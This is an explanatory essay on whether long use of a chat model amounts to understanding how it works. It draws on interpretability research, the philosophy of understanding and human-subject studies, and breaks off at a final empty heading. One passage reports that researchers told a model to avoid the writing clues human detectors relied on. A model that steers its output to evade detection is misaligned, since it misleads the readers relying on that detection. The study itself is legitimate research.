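# Whether talking fluently with a language model amounts to understanding how it works

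## What a language model is and what is known about it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of a text. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained further to answer questions and follow instructions rather than simply continue the text. Many people have spent hundreds of hours talking with one. They learn how it tends to respond, where it fails and which wording gets results, and it is natural for them to conclude that they know how it works.

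Whether talking fluently with a language model amounts to understanding how it works depends on what "how it works" means. It can mean the network's design and training procedure, which engineers wrote and can explain. It can mean the computation the trained network carries out, which nobody wrote and researchers know only in part. Or it can mean the model's behaviour, which anyone can observe.

### One message through a model

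When a user types "What is the capital of France?", a small program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. In his talk *State of GPT*, Andrej Karpathy (2023) put the average token at about three quarters of a word. The list for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 100,352 entries, and the lists for the Qwen 2.5 models have about 152,000, according to a table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The chat program also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and text that the user may never see, such as standing instructions from the developer. The network receives all of it as one sequence.

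Each token then becomes a row of numbers, 4,096 of them in OLMo 2 7B, and these rows pass through a stack of layers. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers. Among the larger open models that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the count runs from 40 to 88. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the running row of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream:

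row after the layer = row before + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with his sport. One attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into one person and retrieves "basketball". Another attention head then carries "basketball" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

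The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what every head and MLP does. OLMo 2 7B has about 7.3 billion of them. Every conversation with a given version of a model uses the same weights. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for each text it processes.

At the last position the network computes a score for every token in the list, and a standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

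*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The operator chooses the temperature, *T*. If one token's score exceeds another's by 2, the first is about 7 times as likely as the second at *T* = 1 and about 55 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. The program draws one token according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

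The sampling step affects what a user can learn from chatting. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the samples a product draws from them. In his account, the bland, agreeable tone that many people think is inherent to these models usually comes from product choices: low temperature, uniform instructions, and training that favours safe phrasing. The impression that a model gets to know its user also usually comes from the product. The weights do not change during a conversation, so what looks like learning comes from earlier messages that are still in the input, or from notes that the product has stored elsewhere and pasted back in.

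### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01 where the text had "Paris", the penalty is 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm computes, for every weight, which small change would lower the penalty, and makes that change:

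new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the penalty

That is the entire learning rule, apart from refinements. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of how modern models are trained, because the Allen Institute released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of its models as well as the final weights. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then on a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents.

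The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, for which the Olmo team used three methods that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Direct preference optimization adjusts the weights using pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces complete answers, a fixed rule checks them, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. For the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and the later training about 9.

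Later training produces the assistant character, a consistent speaker with a recognisable manner. Knowing this character is different from knowing the network that produces it. The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin counts among his misconceptions the idea, which people sometimes have, that the character is a mask or filter over a neutral machine. Products can also have actual filters outside the network. The official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, uses one to overwrite some political answers. Part of the model's censorship is also in its weights, and independent groups have reduced it by retraining or editing them. A user of the app sees a refusal in either case and cannot tell which mechanism produced it.

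### One question at three levels

The design and the training recipe are short and well understood, in the sense that people can write them down completely. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the full algorithm for training and running a small model into 200 lines of code, and he remarks that "Everything else is just efficiency." His larger project nanochat, which produces a working chat assistant with a web page to talk to it, has about 8,000 lines, according to Willison (2025) in *nanochat*. Companies keep many details of their commercial models secret, but their own engineers know them.

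At this level, a full explanation of the model's answer to the question about France would describe the tokenizer, the layers, the scores and the sampling. It would add that the training text contains many passages in which "Paris" follows similar words, and that training on each one adjusted the weights to make "Paris" more likely. This explanation is correct, but nearly all of it would also be true of a model that answered "Lyon".

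A full answer about behaviour would report what the model outputs and under which conditions. If the question is the capital of France, it would include how probable "Paris" is and whether the model still gives that answer when the question is misspelled, when it is asked in another language, or when the user insists on Marseille. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes a test of this kind, with prompts that state a false capital. Larger models tended to give the capital they had memorised rather than the one in the prompt. Researchers can find this without access to the network's internals.

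Quite different learned computations could lead a model to give "Paris" as the capital of France. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick (2024) describes two possibilities. The network might rely on word association, so that "France" and "capital" together make "Paris" likely. Or it might work out an abstract function, capital-of, and apply it to France. Explaining the learned computation requires identifying which of these happens, or what else does, and in which parts of the network.

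Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to explain how a model recalls a country's capital. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 225 prompts that combined 15 countries with 15 ways of asking. They translated the residual stream into words after every layer. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. To find the responsible parts, they replaced the output of individual heads with an average over all the prompts, which hides which country was named, and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. Two heads stood out, and both moved the country's name to the end of the sentence. An MLP then added a component that pushed the result towards the capital. This resembles Pavlick's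 function, though one of the two heads could already turn some countries into their capitals by itself.

Other papers describe the roles of attention and MLPs differently. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) attributes most of the retrieval to attention and much less to MLPs. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes four mechanisms whose contributions add up. For France, that would mean that some heads promote things connected with France, others promote capitals in general, and the model answers "Paris" because both groups promote it. These accounts overlap and may partly describe different models and different kinds of fact. Still, researchers have not settled on one description, even though this is about as simple a question as one can ask a language model and the models that Lv and colleagues examined had at most 7 billion weights.

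Researchers have also made some progress with larger models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on a harder version of the same question, which asks for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The researchers found activity representing "Texas" between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for "California", the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step rather than retrieving a stored answer. Anthropic estimates, however, that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

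### Why the builders do not know

The people who make a language model cannot say how it does what it does, because they make it indirectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares making a model to growing a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without any idea of how it works.

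Sharkey and colleagues' review describes a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Although the researchers had chosen the task, the network and the training rule, and could inspect every weight, they did not know what method the network would learn and worked it out only afterwards.

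In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle to understanding these models is complexity, not secrecy. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, since researchers can record every weight, activation and update, but billions of numbers interact in ways that no one can follow by reading them. They are optimistic about a mathematical theory of training, though they expect it to describe mostly coarse averages, such as how performance improves with more data. They leave the study of particular mechanisms to a neighbouring field, so even a complete theory of this kind might not identify which attention heads carry the word "France".

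### "It just predicts the next word"

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities, so calling it a next-word predictor is nearly right as a description of the procedure. As a description of training, it is now incomplete, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers rather than a match with existing text.

The phrase "predicts the next token" does not describe the computation a language model has learned. For example, a network could predict "95" as the answer to 36 + 59 by using a memorised table of sums or by carrying the 1, as children learn to do. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. All three methods are ways of predicting the next token.

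A model's output can also suggest false things about how the model works. The same team expected the model to write rhyming verse word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. But after a line ending in "grab it", they found the concept "rabbit" active before the second line had begun. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", the line ended in "green". Although the model outputs one token at a time, its computation can involve words that come later in the text.

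The slogan that a language model predicts the next token does carry some information. A network that must always assign probabilities to a next token will produce something plausible even where it has no knowledge, and Anthropic gives this as the basic reason models make things up. We can infer this broad tendency from the training objective, but finding out which names a given model will invent facts about, and what fails inside it when it does, requires research on the model itself.

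Such research takes two main forms. In behavioural evaluation, researchers repeatedly measure a model's outputs on chosen inputs, varying one feature of the input at a time, without looking at the weights or activations. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its weights and activations. Researchers often change an internal state, as in the swap of Texas for California, to see how the output changes.

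## What it takes to understand how something works

A person can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding the weather is harder because it involves seeing how such facts bear on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), modern philosophers wrote mostly about knowledge of single facts, and understanding became a central topic again only at the end of the twentieth century. Much of the work since then is about what understanding requires beyond knowing facts. Fluent users of a language model know many facts about it, so whether they understand how it works depends on what else understanding requires.

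### A grasp of what depends on what

Suppose a woman in a café knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills. Grimm (2015) builds on this case in *Understanding and Transparency*, where understanding why the coffee spilled means picking out the knock as the cause from everything else that was going on, such as the music, the time of day and the colour of the cup. He describes a person who understands this as having a causal map in mind, with a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow wherever one thing depends on another. Understanding a larger system, such as the US House of Representatives, takes a bigger map of the same kind.

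On this view, which John Greco and several others share, what we grasp when we understand something is a set of dependence relations. Most of these are causal, but not all. The properties of a whole depend on its parts, and Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of Socrates, to use an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, supplies a criterion for causal dependence, which in simplified form is:

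*Y* depends on *X* if setting *X* to a different value, while holding fixed the other things that could affect *Y*, would change *Y*.

Setting a value is different from observing it. A barometer falls before a storm, so its reading is a good basis for a forecast, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. Woodward therefore ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

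A person can accept a true causal statement and still be unable to say what would have happened had the cause been absent. Duncan Pritchard imagines a boy whose house has burned down and who believes the fire chief when told that faulty wiring was to blame. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, since he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* that the boy does not understand if he only repeats the explanation to his friends, but understands a little if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound. The fire chief, on this view, understands much more.

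Other philosophers describe understanding as an ability. Alison Hills gives the example of someone who believes, on good authority, that eating meat is wrong because of how farm animals suffer. This person may have nothing to say about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that understanding requires both knowing a reason and being able to draw new inferences from it. Henk de Regt and Catherine Elgin make similar claims about applying what one knows to new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, so understanding needs no special ones. Both sides can accept that the mechanic has this ability, but they disagree about how to classify it.

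Ylikoski (2009) brings the two descriptions together in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. He argues that understanding consists of knowing what depends on what, and that we judge whether people understand by what this knowledge enables them to do. He rejects the idea that understanding is simply having a model of the thing in one's head. In his account, we call that model correct if the person's performance is correct.

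A coherent picture of something can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes he caused the fall. His friends humour him, so everything he has heard fits together, but he does not understand why the person fell. For this reason, most philosophers think understanding requires some degree of truth, though few require every belief to be true. Elgin points out that a child who thinks humans descended from apes understands more about evolution than one who thinks humans did not evolve, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor.

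None of this requires learning from books or laboratories. The Stanford entry mentions the possibility that people first grasp how a thing's parts are connected by handling it, and only later represent those connections in their minds. So we have no reason to rule out in advance that hundreds of hours of conversation could teach someone how a model works.

### Operating a thing, and feeling that one understands it

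In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A boy may play chess correctly without being able to state the rules, and someone who can recite every piece of advice may play it badly. Most cyclists know how to ride in Ryle's sense. But *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes an experiment in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

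English makes it easy to confuse knowing how to operate a device with understanding its mechanism. As Zemla and Corral note, a person who is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. A user who says "I know how ChatGPT works" may likewise mean only that he knows how to get good answers from it.

People also have a feeling of understanding, the sense that something has clicked. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted this feeling. He argued that an answer may remove someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science because it has no clear bearing on experience and can't be tested. Conspiracy theories give many people a strong feeling of understanding, so the feeling is not sufficient for understanding. It is not necessary either, since people sometimes understand a thing without any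 particular sensation. De Regt used this distinction between understanding and the feeling of it to defend understanding against Hempel's distrust. People can wrongly feel they understand something, but that doesn't make understanding subjective, just as false confidence doesn't make knowledge subjective.

Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, suggests that the feeling of understanding is useful even though it is unreliable. Acquiring full knowledge of anything would take far too long, and the feeling lets people stop once they know enough to get by. But it responds to the wrong things. In one experiment that Zemla and Corral review, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, people believed they understood a phenomenon better after hearing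 that scientists understood it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil measured the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. After each explanation, they rated their initial understanding again. They rated it once more after trying to answer a question that experts considered central to how the item works, and a last time after reading an expert's explanation.

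Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell sharply from one stage to the next and that many participants were shocked by how little they had known. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also describes adults as much more accurate about their knowledge of procedures than about their explanatory knowledge. If the same holds for language models, a fluent user who says he can get a good summary from one is probably right, but his claim to know why his wording works deserves more doubt.

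Keil suggests four reasons people overestimate how well they understand things. They mistake what they can see in an object for knowledge they have in their heads. They understand something at one level, such as what a car's brakes are for, and assume they also understand the brake lines and pads. They do not know what a finished explanation would look like, so they cannot easily check their own. And because they rarely have to explain how anything works, they have few past failures to learn from.

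Zemla and Corral tested the idea that people confuse operating a device with understanding its mechanism. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half saw pictures of the devices whole, and half saw pictures of them opened up or in pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the opened ones, and the opened version got the lower rating for 40 of the 41 devices. A second experiment used true-or-false questions instead of pictures, and questions about mechanism lowered people's ratings compared with questions about use. A chat window also shows a language model only from the outside.

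In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had received explanations of an AI system. Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, had no technical training. A display like a spreadsheet showed them how much each input had raised or lowered an individual prediction, and they had to infer from these cases how the system behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. They had more information than a chat user has, because they saw a breakdown of each result as well as the result.

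Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people come to believe they know whatever a search engine or an AI could tell them, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants had credited themselves with detail that they turned out not to have. It would be unfair to call their understanding an illusion just because their explanations were incomplete, since explanations are always incomplete, even in science, as Heck (2026) observes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*. Heck's remedy is to treat every explanation as provisional and look for evidence that would refute it.

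Checking one's understanding is harder for someone studying a language model than it was for the people asked to explain a zipper, who could compare their account with an expert's. Ylikoski warns that scientists are at greater risk of the illusion of understanding partly because they have no such benchmark. For most of what a large language model does, no expert has a complete explanation.

### Levels of understanding

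The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

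A model that answers 36 + 59 correctly can be described at each of Marr's three levels. At the computational level, it adds. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, which could be looking up a memorised table, carrying the 1, or following two parallel paths as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The implementation level is the components that carry out the procedure, and ultimately the computer chips. A person could know that the model adds without knowing which procedure it follows. Knowing only the parts is not enough either. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

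Daniel Dennett made a related distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, so we can expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Most people play against a chess computer this way, assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, without considering its program.

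The design and intentional stances save work, but they depend on assumptions that can fail. If the alarm clock is broken, knowing what it is for won't help predict what it does next, and someone has to look inside. The design stance also fits a language model poorly, because nobody designed how it adds. The intentional stance comes naturally in conversation. Whether it gives real understanding of a model depends on how much the model resembles a person.

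The question "Does she understand it?" is often incomplete, because something can be understood at more than one level. In Ylikoski's example of a personal computer, one person understands the software, another understands the hardware, and most people just use the machine without understanding its internal workings. All of them understand something about the computer, and to compare them we have to ask what each one understands.

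### Five tests, with a driver and a mechanic

Ylikoski lists three ways people can show that they understand something: controlling it, predicting what it will do, and explaining it. For a language model, it helps to split the last two. People can predict familiar cases from memory, so predicting unfamiliar ones is a separate test. People also readily accept explanations that are satisfying but false, so offering one shows little unless the person can also tell whether it is true. The table applies the resulting five tests to a car's brakes.

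| Test | An experienced driver | A mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting familiar cases | Knows roughly how long the car takes to stop on a wet road | Knows this too |
| Predicting unfamiliar cases | May be surprised when the pedal goes soft on a long mountain descent | Expects it, because hot brake fluid can boil, and vapour compresses where liquid hardly does |
| Saying what a behaviour depends on | Names the speed, the road and the pressure on the pedal | Adds the fluid, the lines, the pads and the discs |
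| Changing it by altering what produces it | Can brake earlier or harder, but the brakes themselves stay as they are | Can replace the fluid, let air out of the lines or fit new pads |
| Telling a true explanation from a plausible false one | Cannot judge whether air in the lines or worn pads made the pedal soft | Can let the air out and see whether the pedal becomes firm |

The driver understands how the car responds to its controls, and may well drive better than the mechanic. But she does not know what connects the pedal to the wheels, and on an ordinary day nothing reveals this, because the brakes work. The mechanic's understanding has limits too. He may not know why brake fluid boils at the temperature it does, but he can repair the car without knowing.

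The last test also deals with luck. Pritchard describes a person who happens to consult the only honest source about a fire, when all the others around her give false but convincing accounts. He and Hills think she can understand why the fire started. Perhaps she can, but she could not say why her account is better than the others, and if she had asked someone else, she would have been just as sure of a false one. Someone trying to learn how a language model works from online discussions is in a similar position.

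### Whether correct prediction is enough

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people can predict what a ranking algorithm will do and explain how it works. Each of the 1,250 participants saw a feed of political social media posts sorted by one of 25 algorithms, without knowing which one. After practising with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each description for how well it matched the actual algorithm.

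Some participants predicted well with a wrong idea of how their algorithm worked. One reached 87% accuracy by putting the shorter post on top, although her algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old, when the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. Their rules worked because age correlated with pronouns in this collection of posts. They would have failed on a post from one of those days that was full of "I" and "me", and changing a post's date would not have moved it up the feed.

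Only about 8% of participants reached 80% accuracy or more with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all, and 17% exceeded 70% with such a description. Average accuracy was 97.5% for participants who described the algorithm completely correctly, 90% for those who were close, and 55% for those who were completely wrong. Good prediction was therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that a person had found the right rule.

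For some of the algorithms, GPT-4o, a large language model, rated each post for qualities such as how factual its presentation was. Participants could predict these rankings by judging the same quality themselves, without knowing anything about the model's layers or weights. In Marr's terms, they understood what the system computed without needing to know how. Popowski and colleagues add that this may not be enough to anticipate errors, which often requires knowing a system's internals. Their participants also had about twenty minutes to discover a single fixed rule, whereas a chat assistant does thousands of different things and its users have months to learn about them.

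### An argument for the fluent user

Someone who has spent hundreds of hours with a language model could argue as follows:

1. Whoever can predict and steer a system understands how it works.
2. Fluent users can predict and steer the language model they use.
3. So fluent users understand how it works.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and whether premise 2 is true depends on the evidence about what long use teaches. Premise 1, a claim about understanding, has some support from philosophers. Ylikoski counts prediction and control among the criteria for understanding. Grimm thinks understanding is valuable largely because people want to predict the world and perhaps control it. He also denies that understanding requires words. Infants of 7 to 10 months look longer when a beanbag flies out from behind a screen and nobody turns out to be behind it, which suggests that they have connected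 flying beanbags with people who throw them. New Caledonian crows make similar inferences about moving sticks.

One objection is that people can predict and steer something without knowing its mechanism. A small child can use a remote control and say what each button will do, but few people would say she understands how a television works. Grimm answers this kind of objection by arguing that he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, though he knows nothing of the chemistry. If understanding required the chemistry, it might as well require the physics beneath that, and then almost nobody would understand anything.

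Grimm's examples are about understanding *why* something happened, but premise 1 is about understanding *how a thing works*. The child may well understand why the television came on, since she pressed the button, but she doesn't understand how it works because she can't say what happens between the button and the picture. Grimm is right that we should not demand explanations that reach the most basic level, and explaining how something works doesn't have to end in physics. The mechanic can stop at the parts whose alteration would change how the car brakes.

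A second difficulty is that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Two calculators might both accept numbers up to 999, with one looking up each sum in a complete table and the other adding digit by digit and carrying. Someone who could predict and operate both perfectly would know the same things about each, so this knowledge cannot include how either works. A defender of premise 1 could say that the calculators would behave differently if they were damaged or extended to larger numbers, and that a person who could predict everything would know this too. That is true, but nobody learns to predict altered machines by using intact ones. The defender could also say that the person understands both calculators at Marr's computational level, which seems correct and means that the person understands what they do.

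Some philosophers would object instead that a knack alone is not understanding. Linda Zagzebski finds it implausible that someone could understand the American Civil War without being able to explain it, and Ylikoski holds that science requires people to state what they know. The defender can answer this objection better, because the infants and crows do seem to grasp that one thing depends on another. Being unable to state the reasons is a problem mainly when people disagree. If two users get good results from a prompt but give different reasons why it works, their success does not show which of them is right.

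The defender's best option may be to strengthen premise 1. "Predict" could mean predicting unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, and "steer" could mean altering the parts that produce a behaviour, as the mechanic does, rather than working the controls. Anyone who could do both with a language model would have a strong claim to understand how it works. But premise 2 would then have to be true in the same sense, and a person who only chats with a model can change its input but cannot directly alter its weights or activations.

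## What long use of a language model teaches

A person who uses a language model every day may learn that it praises weak drafts, that it stops following early instructions in a long conversation, and that asking for several versions of a paragraph works better than asking for the best one. Behavioural familiarity is this kind of knowledge of what a model tends to say and do, gained by using it. Premise 2 of the argument for the fluent user was that people with this familiarity can predict and steer the model they use. Several experiments bear on this claim, although most did not recruit long-time users.

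### Recognising a model's writing

Most people cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell which self-descriptions a model had written. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In other research it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Specialist readers may do no better. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), peer reviewers in human-computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at judging whether a person or a model had written an abstract.

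Some people who often use language models for writing are far better at recognising AI text than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to identify AI-written articles among non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch mixed 30 articles from American publications with 30 that a model had written to the same titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers did not use language models, or did not use them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged more than half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for writing and editing. In the same batch, they caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of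 the 300 articles across five batches. They had no training and were never told which answers were right.

These frequent users also explained each decision. About half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". About a third mentioned sentence patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. They also noticed flawless grammar, safe and unsurprising content, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. One of them noticed the names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The infrequent users' theories were worse. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and believed that people write more grammatically than models do.

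Later batches tested whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar cases. They included articles by Claude, paraphrased articles, and articles by o1-pro, a new OpenAI model that none of the five had seen. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the freelancers' clues and told it to avoid them. The majority vote remained accurate throughout, but some individuals did not. One freelancer, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but also flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro often uses both. This freelancer had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in every earlier batch, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid the clues.

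Five people are also too few to show that frequent use produces the skill. The researchers found one outstanding reader, who edited AI text every day, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Their editing experience may matter as much as the hours they spent using ChatGPT.

Feedback may matter too. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short extracts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o as a continuation of the same text. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy. Participants who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

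This may help explain why Russell's frequent users did so well. Someone who edits a model's prose for a living knows which text came from the model, so she sees thousands of correctly labelled examples. Her experience is closer to Milička's feedback condition than to ordinary chatting.

Other recent studies do little to settle the matter. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl found that 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI news from human news, but about 98% of the items came from models, so there was little human writing to compare. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers to a survey. Automatic checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected, and according to the paper, the raters succeeded mostly because respondents did not try to hide their use of AI.

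Still, Russell's frequent users had learned something true and detailed about how these models write. Their knowledge is about the assistant character and finished text, and predicting which questions a model will get wrong is a different task.

### Guessing what a model can do

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function:

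*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) = a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to question *x*′

To measure how people generalize from a language model's answers, researchers asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict them.

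The researchers then used BERT's estimates of human belief to ask how well people's expectations would fit eight actual models. For each pair of questions, the score was

*y b* + *α* (1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the belief, and *α* is the weight on expecting failure where the model does fail. A cautious person has a high *α* and uses the model only when *b* is at least *α* / (1 + *α*). With *α* = 1, that means a belief of 50%, and with *α* = 99 it means 99%.

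GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.57 after scaling to a maximum of 1, but lowest at the 99% threshold, with 0.379. Much smaller models scored higher at 99%, including Alpaca at 0.392. That gap is small, but its direction is surprising because GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight.

An example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She then sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem and assumes that it can do all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong. She gets worse results from the stronger model, even though it is at least as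 good on every question, because she asks it questions it can't answer.

Her inference would be sensible about a person, since students learn single-variable calculus first. It fails when a model's abilities don't follow the order in which people learn them. In the survey, people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, got the economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong. Llama 2 70B also correctly tracked a series of position swaps in a football team, then failed on a puzzle with nearly the same wording.

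Respondents in this survey saw one answer from an unnamed model, so the results describe people's starting assumptions rather than what they learn from long use. Vafa and colleagues leave open whether people generalise better from many answers. Newer models would also get far more of these questions right. But the problem arises whenever a model makes mistakes where people do not expect them, even if its overall score is high. Rarer mistakes also give users fewer chances to learn where to expect them.

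Long use probably corrects some expectations. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues on how people react when a model produces nonsense. Heavy users and people with a background in computer science treated the nonsense as an error and carried on, while novices took it as the model acting on its own and found it uncanny. The experienced users had a better general idea of what they were dealing with, but this does not show that they could predict when the next error would come.

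### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

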